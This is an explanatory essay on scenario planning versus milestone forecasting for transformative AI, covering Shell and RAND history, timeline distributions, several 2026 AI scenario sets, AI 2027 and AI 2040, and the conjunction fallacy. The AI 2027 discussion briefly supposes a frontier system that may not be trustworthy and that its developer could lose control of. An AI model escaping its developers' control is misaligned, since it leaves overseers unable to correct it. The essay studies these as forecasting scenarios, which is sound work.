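# Scenario planning and milestone forecasting for transformative AI: what each can show, how each fails, and how to combine them

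## What a scenario is and what a milestone forecast is

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive, and people who have to plan around it use two methods. Some write scenarios, connected accounts of how events could unfold. Others pick a milestone and assign probabilities to when it will be reached. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that does most valuable mental work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. Scenario writing developed in military and corporate planning, while probability forecasting came from statistics and the study of expert judgement. Practitioners of the two have argued for decades over whether anyone can assign probabilities to events in the distant future at all.

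### From nuclear war to the oil business

A US government report, *Global-Change Scenarios*, defines a scenario as a description of possible future conditions that someone develops to inform decisions under uncertainty. The method began with nuclear strategy, where the uncertainty was close to total. After the Second World War the US Air Force set up the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and its analysts first tried to work out a nuclear strategy by calculation. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) describes one model that produced a plan for a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers carrying no bombs, because the United States had too little fissile material to arm them. The analysts had designed the model only to find a way to overwhelm Soviet air defences, without accounting for the pilots' lives.

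No country had lived through a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers, so planners had no past cases to learn from. Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist at RAND, proposed inventing some. He called what planners would gain from them "ersatz experience".

The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* contains Kahn's own account. He defines a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that leads plausibly to some situation. The analyst follows the sequence, finds the points where a critical choice would change what happens next, and explores the branches. Kahn thought the exercise made analysts less likely to assume the future would resemble the present, and forced them to deal with details they would happily skip in an abstract discussion. When critics called the stories divorced from reality, he replied that a scenario is not a predictive device. He valued plausibility but warned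 against considering only the most plausible cases, because events that observers would have found implausible beforehand keep happening.

*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) reports that two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, approached Kahn in the 1960s, after he had founded the Hudson Institute. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a critical history that draws on Shell's scenario archives, reports that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland attended a Hudson exercise in 1967 that looked ahead to the year 2000. The exercise produced two scenarios, a harmonious world of free trade and a "world of internal contradictions" full of protectionism and state control. In Shell's version of the second, oil-producing countries restricted supply and Western governments responded by regulating the oil companies. Shell's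 computerised planning model at the time predicted steady expansion.

Further Shell scenarios in 1971 and 1972 described a shift of power from oil consumers to oil producers, and in October 1973 the oil crisis hit. Wack later claimed that the 1972 scenarios had let Shell foresee the price rise, and this claim made the method famous. In *Living in the Futures*, however, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) report "no solid examples" of Shell having anticipated developments better than its competitors. Their admission carries some weight because they admire the practice and know it from the inside. One worked on Shell's scenario team, the other was a Shell executive, and they interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the operation. They credit the scenarios with getting managers to think about a comparable crisis before it came, and with letting them discuss uncomfortable possibilities without having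 to take sides.

Scenarios also changed in form between RAND and Shell. Millett points out that Kahn's scenarios were sequences of events, while Wilson and Wack described alternative end states and cared less about the steps leading there. The best-known method follows from this focus on end states. Planners choose two very important uncertainties and combine the extreme values of each to get four future worlds in a two-by-two grid. They then work backwards from each world to ask what would have produced it. Shell never relied much on the grid, and it reduced the number of scenarios in each set over time. Wilkinson and Kupers count six or seven in the early years and three by the mid-1970s, which tempted managers to treat the middle one as the best guess. Two became the norm from 1989.

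### Three kinds of scenario

Shell's sets are exploratory scenarios. Planners describe several different futures, usually without probabilities, to test their plans. They claim only that each future could happen and that a sound plan should cope with all of them. A set fails if it leaves out the kind of future that arrives, or if it is too wide to guide anyone. Scoblic and Tetlock raise the second problem about a RAND study of China in 2050, whose four scenarios were triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. A policymaker who has to prepare for all four has learned little about what to do first.

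A scenario forecast is a single detailed path that its authors offer as their best guess. The best-known example in this field is AI 2027, by the AI Futures Project. Such a forecast can be wrong about what happens or how fast, and readers can check it against events as they unfold.

In a normative scenario, the authors recommend a path without claiming that the world will take it. AI 2040: Plan A is an example, and the idea is as old as Kahn's. Wilkinson and Kupers trace it to France, where Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel developed scenario work that focused on what should happen. A critic can refute such a scenario by showing that nobody could follow the path or that it would not lead where the authors say, but not by showing that governments ignored it.

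A narrative set in 2030 reads the same whether the author means "this could happen", "this will probably happen" or "let us make this happen". A reader who mistakes one for another will judge it by the wrong standard.

### The parts of a milestone forecast

A milestone forecast consists of a defined event and a timeline distribution, which is the probabilities the forecaster gives to each possible arrival date. The event needs a definition precise enough that everyone will later agree on whether it has happened. The choice of definition can also shift the forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

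The probabilities come from three sources. The first is judgement, which researchers collect through expert surveys, prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The second is trend extrapolation, where the forecaster extends a measured series, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, until it crosses a threshold. The third is a model, where the forecaster specifies what drives progress (computing power, investment, the help that AI gives to AI research) and calculates when AI will reach the milestone. The three overlap, since the forecaster has to judge which trend to extend and what numbers to put into the model.

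Here is an invented distribution for the arrival of some AI milestone, as a forecaster might state it at the start of 2027.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 17% | 37% |
| 2029 | 12% | 49% |
| 2030 | 8% | 57% |
| 2031–35 | 20% | 77% |
| 2036–50 | 13% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027, at 20%. The band 2031–35 also holds 20%, but spread over five years, or about 4% a year. The median is the date by which the running total of probability reaches 50%. The total is 49% at the end of 2029 and 57% at the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030. Other percentiles work the same way. The total reaches 25% in 2028, which is the 25th percentile, and 90% at the end of 2050, which is the 90th. This distribution has no ordinary average because "never" has no date to include. That is one reason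 AI forecasters quote medians.

So the forecaster's most likely year is three years before the median, and the two are consistent. The distribution has a long tail of late dates because the milestone could be decades away but cannot arrive earlier than now. Those late dates make the median later without adding much probability to any single year.

This explains why authors can set a scenario in a year before their own median, which confuses many readers. A story has to happen at a particular time, and authors who want the most likely single year will choose 2027. If they moved the story to their median of 2030, they would be describing a year to which they give only 8%. But they also think it 80% likely that the milestone will not arrive in 2027. The story's date therefore doesn't mean that they expect the milestone by 2027, and it doesn't contradict the 2030 median they quote elsewhere.

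The mode is also sensitive to small changes. If the forecaster moves four percentage points from 2027 to 2030, the most likely year jumps to 2028, while the median stays the same. The median, however, depends on how the forecaster treats "never", so two people with identical beliefs can report medians a year apart. If the forecaster leaves out the last row and considers only worlds where the milestone arrives by 2050, the halfway point is 45% of the original total, which the table passes in 2029.

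### Plausibility or probability

Scenario planners in the Shell tradition would object to the table itself. They hold that the long-run future is open in too many ways for anyone to state odds, so a planner can ask only whether a story is plausible. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) reports Wack's complaint that forecasts tend to be wrong when planners need them most. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so their forecasts do well while that holds but miss the major shift that makes a whole strategy obsolete.

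George Wright, who studies scenario methods at the University of Strathclyde, thought long-term probability forecasts extremely unlikely to succeed because forecasters don't get the feedback they need. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. George Wright, April 7, 2016* (2016), he grants that weather forecasters give good probabilities, because they get quick, unambiguous feedback every day. Someone who forecasts events decades away does not. His interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, asked whether he knew of any serious forecaster from roughly 1970 to 2000 who had assigned probabilities to outcomes at least ten years off. Wright did not, partly because people had not made long-term forecasts precisely enough for anyone to score them. Long-range probabilities therefore had no record of success, but hardly anyone had given them a fair test.

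Despite the slogan, scenario planners have always differed over whether to use probabilities. Kahn and Wack used none, but Wilson's team at General Electric attached them to its first scenarios, and two of Kahn's RAND colleagues devised cross-impact analysis, which builds scenarios from probabilities. Millett describes the version he used at the Battelle research institute. The team lists up to 24 factors, gives each two to four possible outcomes, and assigns every outcome a starting probability. Experts then judge how much each outcome would raise or lower the probability of every other one. The software applies those judgements until each outcome either occurs or drops out, and it ranks the resulting combinations by how often they turn up.

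Millett had worked on more than a hundred scenario projects, mostly of this analytical kind, so he is not neutral, but he presents the case against assigning probabilities fairly. The objections are that probabilities imply a precision nobody has, that an unlikely scenario may be the one that most needs attention, and that teams can usually agree that a story is plausible but rarely agree on its odds. Millett replies that people don't treat their scenarios equally anyway. Executives drift towards the ones that fit the company's culture and their own wishes, and having to assign probabilities makes them explain why.

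Treating all scenarios as equally likely, as some planners advise, still assigns them probabilities, and often poor ones. The worry that people will neglect dangers given a low probability is better founded, but it concerns how people respond to the estimate. A planner can think an event improbable and still prepare for it.

The main strength of forecasting is that forecasts can be checked. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Tetlock, a psychologist, ran a team of volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament for a US intelligence research agency. He and Scoblic report that the team's top performers scored 30% better than career CIA analysts with access to classified information, though Tetlock is describing his own project. They also concede that even the best forecasters are hard to distinguish from random guessers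 when predicting three to five years ahead. Many AI milestones are further away than that, so a good short-range score gives only indirect support to a timeline distribution running to 2050.

### Naik's case for scenarios in AI

In July 2014, Vipul Naik (2014) argued in *Claim*, a post on LessWrong, that scenarios are the better tool for thinking about AI progress. He was working under contract for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation then directed by Muehlhauser. His first reason was uncertainty about when AI would match people, with estimates ranging from a few decades to a few thousand years. He also noted that climate researchers and energy companies use scenarios more often as the time horizon lengthens, although he allowed that some of them may be afraid of being proven wrong.

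One objection to scenarios is that nobody can falsify them. If a planner writes one in which AI advances quickly and another in which it stalls, no outcome will count against the pair. Naik replied that putting a number on a forecast does not make it rigorous. He argued that experts who are asked for a year before they have thought the question through will give falsely precise answers, whereas writing a detailed scenario would make them work out how its parts fit together. He admitted that people can get lost in their imagined worlds, and that scenarios suffer from the same lack of feedback as distant forecasts. To address this, he proposed building scenarios in stretches of 10 to 15 years and recording quantitative forecasts for the near and medium term alongside them.

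The reply shows that bad forecasts exist, but not that scenarios can be tested. Another element of his account does make them testable: the early indicators a planner uses to recognize which scenario is under way. Once a scenario's author commits to those indicators, events can count against the scenario, especially if it is a forecast with dates.

Deep uncertainty also favours scenarios less clearly than Naik supposed, because a forecaster can express it by spreading probability over a wide range of dates. Naik quotes an example from Muehlhauser, who thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident either that AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away. Scenario planners rely on rough probabilities more than they admit, since they must estimate them to follow some of their own guides. Naik noted elsewhere in his 2014 series that these guides recommend scenarios of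 similar likelihood, so that a set at 25%, 35% and 40% is acceptable and one at 1%, 10% and 89% is not.

A commenter, jbash, told Naik that he had set up a false choice and asked why anyone wouldn't do both. Later writers on AI have mostly agreed. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends scenarios as a complement to forecasting, on the grounds that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

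## How AI scenarios are built and what they show

Government bodies and think tanks mostly build exploratory sets of AI scenarios by choosing some drivers of change and combining them. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, instead wrote AI 2027 forwards from the present, one period at a time, and followed it in July 2026 with AI 2040: Plan A.

### The two-by-two grid, and working backwards

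The two-by-two grid is the simplest way to make a set of exploratory scenarios. Planners list the drivers that might shape the future they care about, then rank each by how much it matters and how uncertain it is. Drivers that matter but are fairly predictable, such as an ageing population, go into every scenario. The two drivers that rank highest on both importance and uncertainty become the axes. These have to be reasonably independent, because if one usually brings the other with it, two of the four corners will describe implausible worlds.

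The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) covers AI advances and talent trends up to 2030. To illustrate how these two drivers can produce scenarios, suppose a planner assumes that AI progress will be either fast or slow and that workers will be either prepared or unprepared. Fast progress might lead to a boom if workers are prepared and to mass unemployment if they aren't. Slow progress might leave prepared workers waiting for tools that never arrive, while unprepared workers notice little change. The planner then writes an account of each of the four scenarios.

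The next step is backcasting, which means reasoning back from each world to the present. For unemployment to be high in 2030, employers must have begun replacing staff by about 2028. For workers to be unprepared by then, retraining must have started too late, or taught skills that AI picked up soon afterwards. That could happen if governments in 2027 were still relying on employment figures that showed no damage. If the planner can't find a believable chain of events back to the present, they have to drop that corner. If they can, those events are what to watch for.

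Backcasting can also produce a list of actions. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) describes a July 2026 workshop in Washington where 46 leaders from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations mapped two very different AI futures. They worked backwards from both to find actions worth taking in 2026 under either one.

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

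Two axes are few for a subject that involves rival companies, rival governments, technical safety and the labour market. For *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, rejected two-axis methods in favour of morphological analysis, in which planners combine every state of many variables and then remove the combinations that make no sense. The report uses only two variables to introduce its five scenarios to readers: the speed of progress (fast or gradual) and who controls it (one dominant actor or several competing ones).

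The Centre for Future Generations has published how it built its AI scenarios, which makes them the easiest of the AI scenario sets to inspect. The team began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research, and kept the nine in the middle of the causal chain. It dropped public backlash because backlash matters mostly by making other things more likely, such as a treaty or an end to ever-larger AI models. It also dropped job loss, which largely follows from how autonomous AI becomes.

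Each of the nine then got a yes-or-no definition. "Automated AI R&D", for instance, counts as achieved if AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for it. A "multilateral AI safety agreement" requires at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, to agree to binding restrictions on AI models above some threshold.

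Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹, or 512, possible worlds. To thin them out, the team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that it could exclude. This is quicker than reading whole worlds, since excluding one pair removes a quarter of them. Its published account gives four rules:

- No arms race between the US and China unless AI can automate AI research, because governments would otherwise not treat AI as a security priority.
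- No worlds where AI research stays unautomated and alignment (making AI systems share their developers' goals) stays unsolved, because weaker systems make alignment less critical.
- No developer a year ahead of everyone else while the US leads China by less than a year, unless there is a treaty.
- No powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, without large-scale misuse.

The first two rules together leave five of the eight combinations of their parameters, the third leaves seven of eight, and the fourth leaves three of four. Applying all four reduces 512 worlds to 210 (512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4). The team then grouped the remaining worlds into about ten narratives, asking each time whether changing another parameter would alter the lesson for policymakers. This step narrowed the set far more than the rules did, and it rested on discussion within the team, so the method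 is less mechanical than the combinatorics make it look.

Some of the rules also have little to do with whether a world is possible. The team says it left out the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. As a result, an official who uses the set to test a ban on powerful open models will test it only in worlds where those models do serious damage. The arms-race rule is also debatable, since a government might well spend heavily to reach automated AI research before its rival does.

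The team drafted each scenario year by year, and gave scenarios with similar beginnings the same text until some event separated them. Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry, commented on the scenarios. In the first draft of the Arms Race scenario, escalation ended in acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense rivalry more likely, so the published version has both endings. The team also added numbers to help readers compare the scenarios. For example, the largest AI training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the scenario where progress plateaus and 3.5-fold a year in the one where it takes off.

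### The UK and OECD sets

The British government built its scenarios in a similar way, but with more voting by outsiders. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains that officials and more than 70 experts first built scenarios in 2023 from five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Each uncertainty had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other, kept 13 combinations, and had experts vote for the five they found most diverse and informative.

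For the June 2026 update, the office separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from what it does to their jobs. It now places each scenario on six five-point scales. It also leaves UK policy responses out of the scenarios, so that officials can add a policy and ask what would change.

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) build their scenarios from a single driver, AI progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They describe each case in detail, scoring AI from 1 to 5 on nine human abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, and explaining how the world got there. They give arguments for and against most of what they describe, and look for precedents. For a stall, they cite passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly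 from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Eight variants cover the possibility that abilities develop unevenly. In one, AI works well but barely remembers anything.

| Set | Drivers | How the team narrowed them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | 9 yes-or-no parameters, from 25 | Exclusion rules, then grouping by the team | 5 scenarios, each with 2 endings |
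| Government Office for Science, 2023 method | 5 uncertainties with 2 extremes each | Compatibility tests, then an expert vote | 5 scenarios out of 32 combinations |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Pace of AI progress | No combinations to narrow | 4 scenarios with 8 variants |

Sets like these go out of date quickly. In the OECD's stalled world, AI in mid-2030 can complete software tasks that take a person four hours, at a 50% success rate. Hobbs and colleagues got that figure by doubling the level at the time of writing, based on evidence up to October 2025. But the Government Office for Science cites a measurement of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. Progress could still stall, but on this measure it would have to be at a higher level than in the OECD's scenario.

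The sets are also less independent than they appear from their separate publishers. Hobbs and Docherty both advised the Centre for Future Generations, as did Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose estimates of available computing power the centre used as an upper bound. The centre also used the British government's earlier scenarios to support its choice of method. The futures at the Washington workshop drew partly on the OECD paper, according to Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026). All three sets contain both a slowdown and a runaway acceleration, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked independently.

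Convergence Analysis, which runs a network where scenario writers criticise each other's drafts, proposes organising scenarios by strategic parameters, the variables that matter for choosing a strategy. Planning methods differ in how they turn those parameters into scenarios. Ross Gruetzemacher, who studies AI forecasting, has proposed a method he calls scenario mapping, which starts from expert judgement. The analyst draws the developments that experts think could lead to transformative AI as a network, and each route through it is a scenario. The map can also include estimated dates, which makes it closer to a milestone forecast than any of the sets above.

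### Writing AI 2027 forwards

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, instead of starting from the corners of a grid or combinations of parameters. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, used it as the starting point for the next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. Writing forwards keeps writers from bending events to reach a chosen ending, and they say they weren't aiming for any particular one. Starting again let them correct early chapters for problems that only showed up later.

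The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. It draws on trend extrapolations, a quantitative model of AI progress, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises. In these exercises, each participant plays someone with a stake in the outcome and pursues that role's interests. A person playing a rival is less likely than a single author to forget that the rival would react.

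The authors first reached the "race" ending, which goes very badly for humanity. They then wrote a "slowdown" branch from roughly the same premises to show a more hopeful outcome, which took several attempts. The two endings therefore differ in status, because the authors reached the race ending by guessing step by step what would happen next, but wrote the slowdown with a rough idea of the ending they wanted. They insist that they aimed for predictive accuracy and that neither ending is a recommendation.

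### Writing a recommendation: AI 2040

*AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, calls the path it recommends plausible enough to aim for. In its scenario, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists six authors for *AI 2040*, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who were both on the AI 2027 team.

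Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some of the text of Plan A, explains how Plan A was built in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The authors stipulate that the American government makes only good choices, but everyone else has to behave believably, including by trying to thwart America when that serves them. The authors therefore needed a plausible reason for China to sign. Their reason is that Chinese leaders share some American fears about AI and are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

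Since neither side trusts the other, the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, then locate the existing ones, and then move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can audit. This would account for an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries then let their AI capabilities rise together under a shared limit. In the mid-2030s they pause when their AI systems are about as capable as the most gifted humans, and use those systems to work on alignment.

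The missing 1.5% of chips limits how long the pause can last. The authors assume that China hides them and uses them to build a dangerous military AI, which they calculate would take somewhat more than a decade. The treaty might also collapse, and cheaper computing would eventually let small laboratories train dangerous systems. A much longer delay would therefore bring its own dangers. The 2040 date is less firm than the title suggests, though. Alexander says superintelligence follows the safety work so quickly "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs of 2040 thought it would take until 2100 to be sure, people should wait.

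The weakest part of the scenario's design is its assumption that the American government chooses well. Kokotajlo acknowledges in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* that the scenario is deliberately a bit optimistic about the government's choices. That is reasonable in a plan addressed to that government, but it leaves American politics, perhaps the hardest obstacle, untested. One reader who commented on the announcement objected that the story requires political leaders to see AI much as the safety community does by 2028. The same reader asked why the government never takes over the AI companies, since it would have the motive and the legal means. If this reader is right that a government that believed in superintelligence would refuse to leave it in private hands, events would depart from the scenario near its beginning.

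### What a date leaves out

Two of the British scenarios for 2030, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, have the same score for AI capability, 1 out of 5. In Slow Burn, businesses restrict what AI may do, few people lose their jobs, and defenders mostly keep up with attackers. In Open Frontier, freely available models nearly match the best, there are many more competitors, and malicious use is widespread. A forecaster who cared only about when AI outperforms people at most mental work would treat the two scenarios as the same, because it hasn't happened in either.

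Two scenarios with more capable AI, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, also differ in their outcomes. In both, AI can do most tasks that a remote worker could. In Augmented Growth, legal and practical obstacles and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work, and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, employers displace a large share of cognitive workers by 2030, and most of the profits go abroad. A finance ministry would want to know which of the two it was heading for, but it couldn't learn that from even a perfect forecast of when AI would reach that level.

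The order of events also matters. The Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations depends on the result of one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares collapse, and by 2029 people have cheap, useful tools and have had time to get used to them. In the other, the run succeeds, and four months later a rival releases an open model that is nearly as good, with safeguards against misuse. A research group breaks the safeguards in December, and criminals use the unrestricted versions against small firms and local governments.

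In that second ending, governments ban the open publication of large models only in 2028, when the files are already on the internet and nobody can recall them. AI companies start selling better cyber defences around the middle of that year. The outcome is worse than in the ending where the technology failed, largely because attackers get their tools months before defenders get theirs and before the ban. A forecast of when AI will be able to find obscure software flaws might not cover defence, and if it did, it would put the attackers' and defenders' tools a few months apart at most.

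A date also tells readers little about the changes people will notice before it arrives. Plan A is supposed to slow things down by delaying superintelligence until 2040. But *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* points out that the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year, and that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

### Putting a slogan through a scenario

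Before releasing Plan A, AI Futures Project had argued that policy proposals in general should go through this kind of exercise. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. The exercise tests a single plan, unlike an exploratory set of scenarios.

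One example is the idea that America should beat China in a race to AGI. This treatment of it comes from the writer Gwern. Suppose America wins and shows off its AGI. Xi Jinping realizes he has made a terrible mistake, declares a national emergency, and puts China on course for its own AGI within a year. America then has to decide what to do with that year and its millions of AI workers.

A country that reaches AGI a year before China could use its AGIs to hack China's AI programmes, stopping just short of nuclear war. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could placate China by licensing the technology to it, which would give away the lead. Or it could do nothing, enjoy a year of rapid growth, and then face Chinese AGI anyway. These policies carry very different risks of war, and a plan to "win the race" doesn't specify which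 one to follow. Supporters of the plan have to say what the lead is for, and then check that a year is long enough to do it.

The AI Futures Project caught a mistake of its own in the same way. While drafting Plan A, the team had the US and China agree to pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. The team then realised that a robust agreement would need ways to check compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and moved verification up its list of real policy priorities. Someone can support both a pause and verification research for years without noticing that the research has to come first.

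The result of testing a policy against a scenario depends on which scenario is used. The authors also test a law that makes AI developers liable for harm, using the 2027 of their own scenario. OpenBrain's latest system speeds up AI research fiftyfold, nobody knows whether it can be trusted, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of the system, and if it stops, it gives up the lead. The authors can't see liability making much difference at that point. They concede that it could matter to someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI, since in that future courts would function long enough to make companies pay.

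They also accept that a modest measure need not solve the whole problem. For such a measure, they suggest finding a future in which it helps, then asking how likely that future is and how much the writer had to change the main story to reach it. But writing a longer story won't establish how likely that future is.

One commenter on the post pointed out that the test for self-interest is also flawed, because it assumes governments act rationally, when a public insult could change American policy more than any calculation of advantage. The authors say that people may act against their interests as long as the story includes a reason, but the writer still has to guess which of the many possible irrational acts to include.

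### Few paths, and no odds

A scenario team can publish only a few of the possible paths. AI 2027 has one beginning and two endings. The Centre for Future Generations has ten endings, but its yes-or-no parameters hide a great deal of variation. For example, it counts a company as a clear front-runner if it is 12 months ahead of its rivals, but not if it is 11 months ahead. Real events can also cross from one path to another. The Government Office for Science describes its scenarios as overlapping and expects the actual future to contain elements of each.

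The choice of drivers also determines which possibilities the scenarios leave out. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, and admits that this could be wrong. Law, habit or a shortage of computing power might keep very capable systems out of most workplaces. None of the five scenarios combines the highest level of capability with little adoption, so officials who test their employment policies against all of them will still miss that case.

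None of the three institutional sets of scenarios includes probabilities. The Government Office for Science considers them outside its scope, the Centre for Future Generations considered them but decided against them, and Hobbs and colleagues think the future is too uncertain to assign them. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that AI in 2030 could plausibly be anywhere from roughly its 2025 level to broadly better than people. A range that wide, like RAND's four futures for China, gives officials little idea what to prepare for first.

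The AI Futures Project admits that it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI", so a scenario forecast presents everything in it with the same apparent confidence. The project used footnotes and supplements to show where it was more and less confident about AI 2027. In November 2025 it still had to add a note at the top, explaining that 2027 had been the team's most likely year for AGI at publication and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

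## What scenarios do to people's judgement

Causes, motives and consequences make a story more convincing, but every event an author adds makes the story less likely to come true. Psychologists began testing how people judge such stories in the 1970s, and found that most people, including experts, overestimate how likely they are. These findings apply to readers of AI 2027, which is a long chain of events. They also matter to forecasters who break a milestone into steps and multiply the probabilities, because that method can underestimate how likely the milestone is.

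### The conjunction fallacy

Under the conjunction rule, two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because A happens in every case where both happen. For example, the probability that a serious accident happens and the US and China then sign an AI treaty can't be higher than the probability that they sign one at all.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule. They described a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.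 The description makes Linda sound like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, and the students apparently judged how well each statement fitted her. Without the description, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In a new group, 57% still rated the feminist version as likelier. When another group was asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the feminist bank teller. Training in statistics helped when the comparison was easy to see. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake when they rated the two statements. But when the statements were part of a list of eight to rank, 85% of doctoral students in decision science ranked them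 in the wrong order.

The experiments closest to scenario planning used forecasts. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The more detailed scenario received more than three times the probability, even though an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

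No analyst saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. Someone who hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland could reasonably think a diplomatic break more likely once the question mentioned it. If so, the group with the shorter question gave too low an estimate because they hadn't imagined the invasion. Another result partly supports this. Analysts gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. The gap was smaller here, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices. But the two groups' estimates can't both be right, and the experiment doesn't show which was further off.

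Tversky and Kahneman also explain why causes in a scenario are especially misleading. People find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely both are. Suppose an analyst thinks an invasion has a 2% chance, and that a diplomatic break would follow it 20% of the time. The chance of both is 0.4%, but the analyst has just been thinking about the 20% and so guesses too high. A reader of an AI scenario can make the same mistake by judging whether superintelligence would quickly follow automated AI research, without asking how likely automated research was by the scenario's date.

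A question about a health survey supports this explanation. Asked about a randomly chosen man, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, only 29% made the equivalent mistake.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome was feasible, but that people who used them as the main way to estimate probabilities could go badly wrong. They also pointed out that people tend to overrate a plan's chance of success compared with an equally probable failure, because a story naturally follows the plan through a series of likely steps to success, whereas the plan could fail in many different ways, each of them unlikely.

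One simple remedy is to count cases. People commit the conjunction fallacy much less often when they estimate numbers of cases instead of probabilities, an effect Tversky and Kahneman first described. A reader of AI 2027 could imagine 100 possible futures and ask in how many of them AI automates AI research by the date in the story, and in how many of those the rest of the story also happens.

### Listing the ways something could happen

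Detail can also raise an estimate when it should make no difference. Death in "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" is the same event as death in an accident, but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Unpacking a possibility, or listing the specific forms it could take, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternatives lowers it.

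*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested this by giving 59 hospital physicians the case of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same list plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The second group gave an average total of 69% to the same possibilities, which on its list were the three added diagnoses and "none of the above". Its average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

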